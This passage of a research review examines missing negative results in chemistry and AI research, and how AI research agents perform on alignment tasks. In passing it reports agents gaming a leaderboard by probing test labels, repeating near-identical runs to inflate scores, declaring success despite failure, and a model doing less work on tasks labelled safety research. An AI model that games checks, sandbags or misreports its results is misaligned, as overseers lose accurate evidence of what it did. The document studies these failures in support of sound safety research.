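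The papers also differ in how fully they report failures. Di Gianluca and colleagues list the outcome of all 34 attempts, so readers can see where the predictions went wrong. Szymanski and colleagues plot the outcome of every recipe, but they describe their file of refined X-ray data as covering only the successful syntheses. An outsider checking whether the A-Lab overlooked an interesting by-product, like the platinum compound from the crucible, would also need the X-ray patterns from the failed syntheses.

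The best evidence of an agent getting stuck comes from a simulation in which the researchers had invented the chemistry and so knew what was possible. Werbrouck, Lindsay and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Knowledge Discovery in Atomic Layer Processing*, gave language-model agents a simulated reactor for growing thin films and asked them to work out how some fictitious chemicals behave. In one version, the film grew properly only if the agent heated one chemical from 300 K to about 550 K and supplied it for at least 40 seconds at a time. In every run, the agent settled on conditions that gave very little growth. Doubling the time available made no difference. When the researchers added a hint about how much a single layer should weigh, the agent found the right explanation in one run in three.

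The agents could not have read about these chemicals, so a shortage of published failures does not explain why they got stuck. They may still have carried over expectations from real reactors, such as how long to supply a chemical. But the hint about weight only let the agents see that their films were growing too slowly, and gave them no new chemistry. This suggests that some of them had stopped exploring because they did not know they were failing.

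## AI agents doing machine-learning and alignment research

Most machine-learning experiments are programs, so an AI research agent can run one from start to finish and try hundreds in a week. Agents have done very well on alignment problems with a clear score. They have also tended to converge on a few familiar methods, and the published literature is one of several possible reasons. Nobody appears to have measured how the absence of failures from the alignment literature affects the agents that learn from it.

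### Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment

People may eventually have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers study a small version of this problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model labels the examples that a stronger model learns from. The goal is for the strong model to become much better than the weak one. In the experiment Wen and colleagues published with Anthropic in April 2026, the weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong model had 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

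The researchers scored each training method by its performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (fully supervised student − teacher)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would reach 80% if it learned from correct labels. A method that gets the student to 75% using only the teacher's labels has a PGR of 0.75.

Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel, found a method with a PGR of 0.97 within five days, or 800 hours of agent time. Two of the researchers had spent seven days on the same problem and reached 0.23. The agents' work cost about $18,000.

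The comparison favours the agents because the researchers only tuned four published methods, while the agents were free to invent their own. The agents could also submit predictions for the test examples as often as they liked and see the score each time, so part of the 0.97 may come from choosing whichever method suited those examples. Some agents worked out correct labels by changing their answer to a single example and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team detected and disqualified entries that gamed the scoring.

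Results on other tasks are a better measure of the methods. The agents' best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and the coding score was still double what the researchers' methods achieved. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding.

The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It raised the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. (Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to Wen and colleagues it had a PGR of 0.78.) The researchers suspect they adapted it poorly, because they tried only one simple way of reading the model's own preferences. They also acknowledge that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with.

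### How the agents' ideas converged

People had given each of the nine agents a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, or changing how much weight each training example gets. Wen and colleagues also ran nine agents with no assigned directions. These agents soon settled on a few approaches, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Their best PGR was almost triple the researchers' 0.23, but well short of the 0.97 reached by the agents with assigned directions.

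Wen and colleagues tracked how varied the agents' ideas were by their entropy over eleven families of method. Nine agents with one idea each can cover at most nine families, so the maximum entropy is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, rather than the log₂ 11, or 3.46 bits, that eleven equally popular families would give. If five agents chose self-training and the other four each chose a different family, the entropy would be 1.88 bits.

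The maximum possible entropy also falls as agents finish their work. Wen and colleagues plotted the entropy until fewer than five agents remained, and the maximum for five agents is only 2.32 bits. Part of any late decline may therefore come from agents stopping, although the team without directions converged early.

The researchers concluded that assigning directions prevents this collapse. But they ran only one team under each condition, and agents that read the same forum influence one another, so one lucky early result could have drawn a whole team toward self-training. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether agents can keep their search broad on their own, since people supplied the directions.

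In a preliminary test, the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments began, and these ideas also leaned heavily toward self-training. Shared scores cannot explain that, because there were none yet. The literature, preference training and the wording of the request could all still explain it.

### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) extended this approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour. For each, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train a small open model to behave better. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The agents could not use benchmark data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

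| Failure | What the model does | Share of the gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of the goal | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it privately knows is false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its answer | 60% |
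| Privacy violation | Reveals or misuses personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a supplied source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | 26% |

Chen and colleagues measured each failure with three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that a method closed, then took the geometric mean of these shares. Uneven results lower this kind of average. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 1% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 54% but a geometric mean of 19%. If a method brings no improvement on even one benchmark, it scores zero. The researchers also rejected methods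 that clearly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

Using several benchmarks was important. In a separate test on jailbreaks, three teams each optimised a single benchmark. All three improved on their own benchmark, but on the benchmarks they had not seen, the winning methods changed the model's average score by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

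The main methods carried over better to new tests and larger models. On a benchmark hidden from the agents, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The gains also persisted when the researchers applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, though these still had only 4 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers had used the hidden benchmark to help choose which methods to try on the larger models, so the cleaner evidence comes from Petri, a tool that runs simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. In Petri's tests, trained models did better than untrained ones on almost every failure, at both the original and larger sizes.

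Chen and colleagues also tested the approach on a much stronger model. Agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training, that version closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The agents had optimised for that same audit, so this result doesn't show that their training was nearly as good overall.

### How the agents compared with researchers

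Chen and colleagues paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

However, this compares the best of roughly 150 tested methods with a few untested proposals. The researchers could not run their ideas, fix them or check whether they harmed the model's other abilities. On three of the seven failures, no human idea passed the capability check with a score above zero. Chen and colleagues accept that this is not a direct comparison and suggest that agents find promising methods and people refine them.

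People may still propose less predictable ideas than agents do. Claude models rated how surprising each idea would be to someone who knew the literature. The human ideas averaged 42 out of 100, a random sample of the agents' ideas averaged 33, and the winning methods averaged 36. These ratings depend on how well the Claude models represent the literature, and those models may miss the same things the agents miss.

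### Whether the literature caused the convergence

The agents mostly used one or two techniques for each failure. Of their methods for sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a 2023 paper. Of those for power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature, and Anthropic also says the agents mostly converged on methods favoured by published research.

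The literature probably contributed, but the rules also encouraged the same approach. The agents could not copy a stronger model, so the model's own answers were an obvious source of training data. They also shared a leaderboard and could extend one another's code, which made an early success easy to build on. On jailbreaks and concealed uncertainty, they switched to preference optimisation once it scored better, so they were not simply following precedent. The methods were also more varied than the 98% figure suggests, since about three-quarters of those for sycophancy also altered the model's internal activations, usually to produce better training examples.

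Another experiment suggests that assigning directions may not prevent convergence. Chen and colleagues ran three types of agent team on jailbreaks, with seven teams of each type. The first type had no human ideas, the second had five agents that all started from the same human idea, and the third had agents that each started from a different one. The researchers sorted the methods into eight families and measured the entropy of every eleven consecutive methods, which could reach about 3 bits. Teams with five different ideas started at 1.9 bits and those with one shared idea at 1.5 bits, but this difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the search, all three types of team were near 0.4 bits, about the entropy of ten methods from one family and one from another.

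These results seem to conflict with those of Wen and colleagues, but the setups differed. The agents in August started from specific proposals, which they could abandon, instead of vague directions. The August result is still stronger evidence because it comes from seven teams per condition. The lack of breadth in August also did no obvious harm, since all three types of team reached similar scores.

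Chen and colleagues found some useful ideas outside the agents' usual range by running two more searches that rejected any proposal an AI judge considered too predictable. The best score on sycophancy rose from 23% to 34%, while the score on power seeking stayed at 41%. In the Petri conversations, the unusual method did much better than the ordinary one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. So the ordinary search had missed at least one worthwhile method for power seeking, which fits the definition of exploration collapse. It is less clear that the search missed a better method for sycophancy, because scores can vary a lot between runs with the same setup.

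The experiment that came closest to testing the effect of the scientific record had agents work on sycophancy without internet access, either with or without a survey of earlier research. Agents with the survey closed 29.4% of the gap, and those without it closed 20.7%. This suggests that the literature helped, but each figure comes from a single run. Comparing several runs of each kind would show whether the survey also reduces the range of ideas agents try. If agents without the survey still used the same technique 98% of the time, the survey could not be the reason, though papers in the model's pretraining data might be.

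### A society that gives credit for negative results

Agents may explore differently when they do not have to produce a success. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment by Ahmad and colleagues in which 936 agents, run by 35 human-led laboratories, wrote and reviewed 936 studies. Most of the studies trained or examined language models with up to 14 billion parameters. People chose the topics and provided the computers, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers.

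Negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, and other agents cited them just as often. Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis, well below the share of strong results in the survey experiments that Franco and colleagues traced, even counting the unpublished ones. The agents clearly reported many failures, but their low rate of support could also mean that they tested weaker ideas or ran less sensitive experiments. Comparing them with social scientists cannot separate these explanations.

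Many of the negative results may also have been misinterpreted. Of the 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% treated a non-significant difference as proof of no effect. King points out that a negative result can be interpreted only if the experiment was sensitive enough to detect the predicted effect. Suppose a new training method raises a model's accuracy from 70% to 75%, and an agent tests the old and new models on separate sets of 200 questions. The difference will be statistically significant only about one time in five. The other four times, an agent that treats a non-significant difference as proof of no effect will report that a useful method does not work.

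Adding these reports to the literature would reduce reporting bias, but their mistakes could mislead agents that trust them, and reviewers may not catch those mistakes. In the society's own journal, agent referees that read only the text found the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. They were much more reliable when they could run the code.

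The society also provides evidence that shared scores narrow a search. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores clustered around an early leader instead of exploring. This effect doesn't depend on gaps in the literature, and it may have occurred in both Anthropic experiments. Sharing results can still help. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum and leaderboard from one sycophancy run, the best score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, though that could be ordinary variation between runs.

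One possible compromise is to share results less often. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes about ten thousand agents that exchange results at periodic conferences. Agents compete for computing time by submitting proposals, so a laboratory loses no credit for a negative result. When asked to improve the pretraining of language models, the laboratories still converged on one approach, building a large model from a smaller trained one. One laboratory reported that this saved about 30% of the computing needed for the same quality, but others that tested the claim disagreed. Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared their society with agents organised in other ways.

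According to Maier, the 936 agents also produced fewer new ideas than people. In continual learning, the study of how models can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, 20% of the agents' 125 studies introduced something new, such as a method or benchmark, compared with 90% of 166 human papers. But the human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, which tend to select for novelty, while the agents' archive also contained their failures. The novelty gap was much smaller, at 0.39 points out of 10, in a comparison with 202 human preprints, which had not gone through that selection.

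### Discovering a method from start to finish

Agents have been less successful when they had to produce a new technique comparable to a good human paper. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports early results from InnovationEval, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong baseline. Owen and Bye compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published technique in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

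Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but only 15% after Owen and Bye adjusted for how much its method slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved none of the improvement. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which let random variation raise their scores. Chen and colleagues found 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 methods, and 26 of them took this form.

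GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 fell short of the SDPO paper's results even though they had probably seen the paper in training. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. If someone used its logs to teach future agents which ideas fail, those agents could learn to avoid a method that works.

InnovationEval also depends on a selective human record. SDPO is a published success, and nobody knows how many researchers tried to beat the same baseline and failed. These agents did much worse than one successful human project, but the test doesn't measure how they would compare with a typical attempt.

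In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research questions that can't be graded with a single score. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 in model credits for each. The researchers who had written those papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents handled all the engineering, but they dismissed promising hypotheses after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and presented these weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. The evidence is limited, because the test covered only two papers and the reviewers knew that agents had written them, but a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

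### Arguments for and against automating alignment research

The main argument for automation is that human researchers have more promising ideas than time to test them. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour, excluding GPUs, compared with the $150 an hour they paid people. Anthropic argues that agents may not need good judgement about which ideas to pursue if they can test enough of them cheaply. The scarce skill would then be designing reliable evaluations that agents cannot cheat. Anthropic also hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could help train agents for research that is harder to score.

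Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, doubt that success on scored problems will carry over to the real aim of alignment, which is to ensure that a powerful system will not cause serious harm after its release. Nobody can safely test this by releasing the system, so researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much these reveal. People make systematic mistakes in such judgements, and agents trained to please human reviewers could learn to make the mistakes that the reviewers miss.

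Combining results is also risky when they share an assumption. Suppose ten papers each support the claim that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten depend on an assumption with a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors to overlap more than people's, because the agents share training data and often the same underlying model. For example, the agents could all trust a popular test that does not work because reports of its failure were missing from what they had read.

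The two sides agree on a good deal. Chen and colleagues limit their claims to problems that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and acknowledge that some failures are too new or rare to have a benchmark. Their results also partly support the worry about substitutes. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 in the Petri conversations, where lower is better, while the median method on the agents' leaderboard scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7. The winner's higher place on the leaderboard therefore brought no measurable improvement over the median method on this broader test. For prompt injection, the winner did only slightly better than the median method, at 2.1 against 2.5. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these failures, so they leave open whether higher benchmark scores stop helping.

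### What the alignment record leaves out

Alignment researchers, like chemists, abandon projects without publishing them. Wen and colleagues say that researchers usually publish their final successes and leave out the promising ideas they tried hard but failed to make work. Some papers do report failures. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes four agent-run projects in machine learning and AI safety, three of which failed. It lists recurring problems, including a bias toward training data and declaring success despite obvious failure. Wen and colleagues also reported that their method did not help in production. But alignment research seems to have no equivalent of the TESS archive, so nobody can say what share of the failures is missing.

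Much of the relevant work also happens inside companies. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) tracks public discoveries and warns that AI companies may be making others that they do not disclose. They may also be leaving their failures undisclosed. It is especially useful to know when a method that works on a model with 4 billion parameters fails on a commercial one, but few people outside the companies can afford to find out.

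Other gaps would remain even if researchers published every result. Chemists can use X-rays to confirm that a crystal formed, but alignment researchers have no agreed measure for some of their most important goals, including whether a model would behave well when it believes nobody is checking. A record of failures on one honesty test may be weak evidence about honesty in general. A failure may also result from the agent's lack of effort. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra completed less of a coding task when the instructions described the task as safety research.

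The evidence from chemistry therefore applies to alignment only by analogy. Chauhan gives rough estimates of the null result gap for psychology, drug discovery and cancer biology, but none for alignment. The chemistry evidence shows that a selective record can mislead a model, but it does not measure how much a selective alignment record misleads agents. That effect could well be smaller for cheap experiments, because agents can repeat the missing failures themselves. At the $22 an hour that Wen and colleagues report, an agent that spends a whole day on a dead end wastes about $530. The effect could be larger for experiments on commercial models, which are too expensive to repeat routinely, and for goals that nobody can measure well.

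Sharing failures may also matter more for agents than for people. Tomašev and colleagues argue that agents that are built on similar models and read the same papers are likely to follow the same paths, so many of them could waste time on the same unpublished dead end.

Researchers could measure the effect with tools they already have. Wen and colleagues' system records every negative result by default, and both Anthropic teams have released their code. Researchers could give half of the agent teams a survey of successful methods and the other half the same survey plus a log of failed ones, detailed enough to show how sensitive each experiment was. Comparing the agent teams' scores, their range of ideas and the number of failures they repeated would show whether the missing results matter for that problem. Repeating the test with scores hidden from other agents would help separate the effect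 of the log from the agents' tendency to converge on whichever approach scores best early on.

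## Random sampling as a remedy

Logging failures fixes part of the record, but a log does not cover experiments that nobody runs. Random sampling is the simplest way to get results for some of those experiments. It lets researchers estimate how often neglected options work, which they cannot do from chemists' usual records. However, it finds rare successes slowly, and it works for research ideas only after somebody has listed them.

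### Correcting a lopsided sample

When a computer draws experiments at random, researchers know the chance it had of selecting each one. They can then correct for having tested some regions more heavily than others. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting:

estimated success rate = (1/N) × Σ (yᵢ / πᵢ)

Here N is the number of permitted conditions, and the sum covers the conditions the laboratory tested. For each of these, yᵢ is 1 if the reaction worked and 0 if it failed, and πᵢ is the chance that the plan would select that condition. A condition with a 1-in-16 chance of selection counts 16 times, because it represents itself and 15 others that the computer did not select.

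Suppose a laboratory permits 1,000 conditions, with true success rates of 60% near pH 8 and 20% elsewhere. It tests 50 random conditions from each region and gets typical results:

| | Near pH 8 | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted conditions | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Conditions tested | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Chance of selection | 1 in 4 | 1 in 16 | |
| Successes | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Successes after weighting | 30 × 4 = 120 | 10 × 16 = 160 | 280 |

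The raw success rate of 40% is too high because half of the tests were near pH 8. The weighted rate is 280 out of 1,000, or 28%, which is the true average. In practice the estimate would vary by chance, with a standard error of about 5 points.

The formula works only if every permitted condition had some chance of selection, those chances are known, and the data include failures as well as successes. When chemists choose the conditions themselves, the true chances are unknown. Notebooks can be used to estimate how often chemists chose each pH, but they may not record that a chemist skipped a mixture because it looked cloudy, and weighting cannot correct for unrecorded reasons.

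The random vanadium borate reactions allow this kind of correction. Each reaction had about a 19% chance of being assigned pH 8 and about a 4% chance of being assigned pH 2. For an average that treats every pH equally, each reaction at pH 2 should count about five times as much as one at pH 8. The chance of pH 1 was only about 0.5%, or two or three reactions in the whole set, which is too few to be informative under any weighting.

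### A procedure for drawing experiments

Jia and colleagues recommend listing the options, choosing distributions that leave out whatever is impossible or impractical, and sampling from them. This is structured random sampling. A laboratory could put it into practice like this:

1. List the variables and the values each can take, including values that nobody in the laboratory normally uses.
2. Exclude combinations that are unsafe, impossible or unaffordable, and write down the reason for each exclusion.
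3. Choose a distribution for each variable. It can favour promising values as long as every permitted value keeps a reasonable chance.
4. Have a computer draw all the experiments before anyone runs the first one, and save the program so that others can check the draw.
5. Run the experiments in random order, so that a gradual change in equipment or technique does not affect one region more than another.
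6. Record every outcome, along with any experiment that somebody skipped or spoiled.

If a laboratory replaced an inconvenient draw with an easier one, habit would again influence which experiments are run. If a drawn experiment turns out to be unsafe, the laboratory should change the exclusion rule and apply the new rule to every draw.

Jia and colleagues overstate their case when they write that their process "removes anthropogenic bias", because people still choose the ingredients on the list, set the bounds and define success. An ingredient that nobody thought of has no chance of selection. The vanadium borate experiment had one upper limit for every amine, so it never tested larger amounts of the amines that dissolve well. A new compound that formed only a powder counted as a failure, although the four-point score lets another researcher apply a looser definition later. The procedure's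 advantage is that these judgments are in writing, so other people can challenge them.

### Simulated scientists

In a simulation, the programmer knows the truth and can measure how close each strategy comes to it. In *Against theory-motivated experimentation*, Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman simulated groups of five or ten scientists studying an invented world. Each possible observation was a point in a space of 20 or 100 dimensions, and the points fell into 2, 10 or 30 clusters. A scientist's theory was a small neural network that compressed each observation into three or six numbers and then approximately reconstructed it from them. Each group collected 300 observations and shared data or theories along the way.

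The scientists could look for observations that would confirm their theory, ones that might falsify it, ones on which their theories disagreed, or ones unlike anything they had seen. They could also combine these strategies or choose at random. In 11,372 simulations, random choice led to the theories that best described the world as a whole. The theory-driven strategies appeared to do better when the researchers tested each theory only on the data its own group had collected, so scientists who saw only their own data would think these strategies were working. Starting the groups with up to 100 random observations did not change which strategy did best.

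Several of the simulation's assumptions favour random sampling. The final test used observations representative of the whole world, and random sampling collects the same kind. The goal was a good general description, so a group gained nothing extra by finding something rare and valuable. Every observation required the same resources, and the simulated scientists could sample perfectly at random, which Dubova acknowledges real scientists cannot do. In the Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026), Dubova cautions that it is too early for scientists to give up carefully designed experiments.

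Musslick, Hewson and colleagues (2023), in *An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research*, tried a more realistic world. (Dubova was also an author, so the two studies are not fully independent.) They simulated people doing four psychological tasks, such as choosing between lotteries or naming the ink colour of a printed word, using established models of how people behave. A program ran 50 rounds of ten experiments and fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to the results. The researchers then measured its error over all permitted conditions and compared four strategies with random choice:

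| Strategy | Tests conditions where | Tasks with lower error than random | Tasks with higher error | Tasks with no clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Earlier tests are furthest away | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Least confident | The prediction is closest to 50:50 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Model comparison | Two versions of the model disagree most | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Falsification | The model is probably most wrong | 1 | 3 | 0 |

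Model comparison had an error almost 40% higher than random choice on two tasks, but only 1% and 4% higher on the other two. Falsification beat random choice only on lotteries, where its error was about 2% lower.

Musslick and colleagues attribute random sampling's success to the greater variety of its results. Their evidence is weak. They cite a correlation of 0.51 between a model's final error and the variance of its data, but a positive correlation means that more varied data went with larger errors. The correlation also pools four tasks that differed greatly in both error and variance. Within single tasks, the least-confident strategy produced much less varied results than random sampling, yet had about the same error on three of the four. Some strategies may still have done poorly because they covered a narrow range of conditions, but variance in the outcomes does not measure that range.

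### Simulations in which guided experiments won

Other simulations favour guided experiments. In *ATLAS*, Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues (2026) observed the choices of two simulated learners under different reward schedules to work out how the learners made decisions. Their system trained a set of neural networks on the data so far, then designed the schedule on which the networks disagreed most. After 100 experiments, it had recovered the correct structure of both learners in all eight runs. Random schedules needed 1,000 experiments to do as well.

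The results probably differ partly because these networks could represent the learners accurately, whereas a logistic regression could only approximate the psychological models. Éltető and colleagues note that random experiments sometimes work better when the available models are too restrictive. But guidance can still help when the models are flawed. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Outgrow a Theory*, built 400 simulated systems to test what happens when a program's initial models might all lack the same mechanism. With 32 experiments, the program recovered the right mechanism in 58% of cases when it chose conditions where the models disagreed, compared with 47% when it spread the experiments evenly.

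### The cost of finding something rare

Jia and colleagues say they designed their random reactions to give a neutral estimate of how often each amine works, not to explore efficiently. Random sampling can take a great many experiments for a chemist who needs only one success.

If 1 in 1,000 conditions succeeds, the chance of at least one success in n random trials is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. For 1,000 trials this is 63%, so more than a third of projects of that size would find nothing. A 95% chance takes about 3,000 trials, or 100 days for a robot that runs 30 reactions a day. Of the random vanadium borate test reactions, 37% succeeded, and at that rate seven trials would be enough for a 95% chance.

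Success rates this low are easy to reach when several variables have to be right at once. Suppose a reaction works only if each of five variables is in the right quarter of its range. Only 1 in 1,024 random draws will succeed. A chemist who can guess which half of each range contains the right quarter can improve these odds, but the best way to use the guesses depends on how reliable they are:

| How the laboratory draws each variable | Success rate if all five guesses are right | Success rate if one guess is wrong |
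|---|---|---|
| Evenly over the whole range | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 75% of draws from the favoured half | 1 in 135 | 1 in 405 |
| Only from the favoured half | 1 in 32 | 0 |

Sampling that favours the chemist's guesses but still includes the alternatives works better than uniform sampling, even when one guess is wrong. It also keeps every option's probability above zero, so the weighting formula still works. Strict limits make sense for safety, but they are risky when based only on a hunch.

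If 1,000 randomly chosen conditions all fail, the laboratory can still say with 95% confidence that no more than about 0.3% of the permitted conditions work. The same number of failures under conditions that people chose by habit would not support such a claim about the ones they didn't try.

### Spreading experiments evenly

Plain random draws leave gaps. If a laboratory draws ten pH values at random from a range divided into ten equal bands, three or four of the bands will usually be empty. Variables can also be correlated by chance, as *Rapid Experimentation with Python Considering Optional and Hierarchical Inputs* (2025) warns. If most of the high-pH reactions also contain a lot of amine, it is hard to tell which of the two affected the results.

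Space-filling designs spread the experiments out. A Latin hypercube, one of the common designs that *mlr3mbo* (2026) describes, divides each variable's range into as many bands as there are experiments and places exactly one experiment in each band. *Design of Experiments for Emulations* (2025) notes that a randomly generated Latin hypercube can still cluster along a diagonal and leave large regions empty. Some versions prevent this by keeping the points as far apart as possible. A Sobol sequence, another space-filling method, generates points that look random but cover the space more evenly than random points do.

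Space-filling designs are often only slightly better than plain random draws. On one test problem with four variables, *How Many Initial Points Does Bayesian Optimization Need?* (2026) found that starting with a space-filling design instead of random points saved between one and two rounds of search. A Latin hypercube covers each variable separately, not every combination. Five variables with ten bands each make 100,000 combinations, and ten experiments can test only ten of them. In simulations by Musslick and colleagues, choosing the most novel condition did about as well as random choice. In those by Dubova and colleagues, it did worse, perhaps because it picked outliers that gave little information about typical observations.

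Spreading experiments evenly helps more when there are few of them and the target is a narrow range of one variable. In *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery*, Cang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol look for the equation behind an invented system. The output fell smoothly as one input rose from 0 to 10, except for a hidden peak that covered 7% of the range. Each model chose 24 conditions per trial, and Cang ran 32 trials with the peak in different places.

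Sonnet 5.5 measured inside the peak in 59% of the trials and GPT-6.1-Sol in 3%. Random draws would do so 82% of the time (1 − 0.93²⁴). Repeatedly testing the middle of the widest gap did so in every trial, although this method was set up in advance to search the right one of the three inputs.

About four-fifths of the values the models chose for this input were whole numbers. Sonnet 5.5 found 19 of the 23 peaks that contained a whole number and none of the nine that lay between whole numbers. Chemists also like round numbers, so the models may have learned this habit from people's writing, but the experiment did not test this.

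### Reserving some experiments for random choice

Finding the peak was not enough to recover the equation. Over a larger set of 64 trials, Sonnet 5.5 recovered the correct equation in all ten trials in which it measured at least three different points inside the peak, but in only one of the 22 in which it measured one or two. Random draws would put three or more points inside the peak only about 23% of the time. So although random search would find the peak more often than Sonnet 5.5 did, it might not recover the equation any more often than Sonnet 5.5's 22% in the main trials.

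This is a good argument for a mixed plan, in which a laboratory chooses a fixed share of its experiments at random and uses the rest to follow up on promising results. De Ath, Everson and colleagues (2019), in *Greed is Good*, tested such plans on ten optimization problems. Choosing what a model predicted would be best, with an occasional random pick, generally worked at least as well as more elaborate methods. *Exploration strategies for Gaussian process bandit optimization with inference regret guarantees* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to keep the random part simple, which is that random draws mixed in with guided experiments cover the space almost as well as points that an algorithm has carefully spread out.

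The best share of random experiments depends on the budget. If a quarter of the 24 experiments in Cang's task were random, those six would have only a 35% chance of hitting the peak. Timing matters too. Sonnet 5.5 solved nine of the 11 trials in which it got a strong signal from the peak by the ninth round, and none of the eight in which the signal came later. Cang therefore recommends spreading out the early experiments and concentrating the later ones around anything unexpected. A laboratory with a larger budget could make some random draws throughout, in case the early ones missed something.

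The most successful method that Ma and colleagues tested also reserved some of its effort for exploring the full range of experiments, and it recovered 89.5% of the hidden mechanisms. But it had several other new features, and the main comparisons do not isolate the effect of the exploration.

A mixed plan also keeps the weighting formula usable. If a fifth of the experiments are drawn at random from the whole permitted range, every condition has at least a fifth of the chance of being chosen that it would have in a fully random plan. The simplest way to estimate the overall success rate is to use the random fifth alone. Those experiments can also provide a fair test of a model trained on the others.

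### Drawing research ideas at random

A pH is easy to draw at random because everyone agrees on the possible values, but there is no agreed list of possible research ideas. Jessica Hullman (2022), in *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?*, points out that sampling from a space at random already requires a theory of what the space contains. Hullman also doubts that people trying to choose arbitrarily can avoid favouring what they already think is important. Dubova replied in the comments that perfectly theory-neutral experiments are probably impossible, but so are perfect attempts at falsification.

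Sometimes researchers can write the list of cases to sample from. One reader of Hullman's post described a dispute in behavioural game theory over the Nash equilibrium, a standard prediction of how people will play a game. Supporters and critics each ran experiments on games that suited their own view. This led to the idea of testing the prediction on randomly selected games.

Machine learning is a harder case, but researchers can list some of the options, such as datasets, model sizes and training settings. They can also list broad families of methods, like the eleven that Wen and colleagues used to sort their agents' ideas. People chose the agents' directions in that experiment. If researchers instead drew a family at random for each agent, they could estimate how well each family works without relying on anyone's hunch about which agents should try it.

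Another option is to have a language model write a large pool of ideas, remove the unworkable ones and choose among the rest by lottery. *Randomness in Science* suggests a similar lottery for hiring scientists from among candidates who meet a threshold. A lottery prevents a judge's taste from deciding between acceptable ideas, but it reproduces any skew in the pool. If 600 of 1,000 ideas are versions of self-training, about 60% of the draws will be too. Grouping the ideas into families of similar ones, then drawing a family and an idea within it, would fix this, but the result would depend on how the families were defined.

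The draw should come from a random-number generator, since an agent that picks "at random" may follow habits like the preference for whole numbers. Even then, an idea that the model never writes cannot be selected. The weighted success rate would apply only to the ideas in the pool, not to those missing from both the model's output and the literature.

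## Active learning as a remedy

Random sampling tests conditions that earlier results make unpromising as often as any others. Active learning avoids this by using the results so far to choose each new experiment. On chemistry and materials data, it usually finds good conditions several times faster than random choice, though it sometimes does no better or does worse. It can lead a laboratory to try unfamiliar conditions, but only those that people included in the search, and only if the model's uncertainty about them is realistic.

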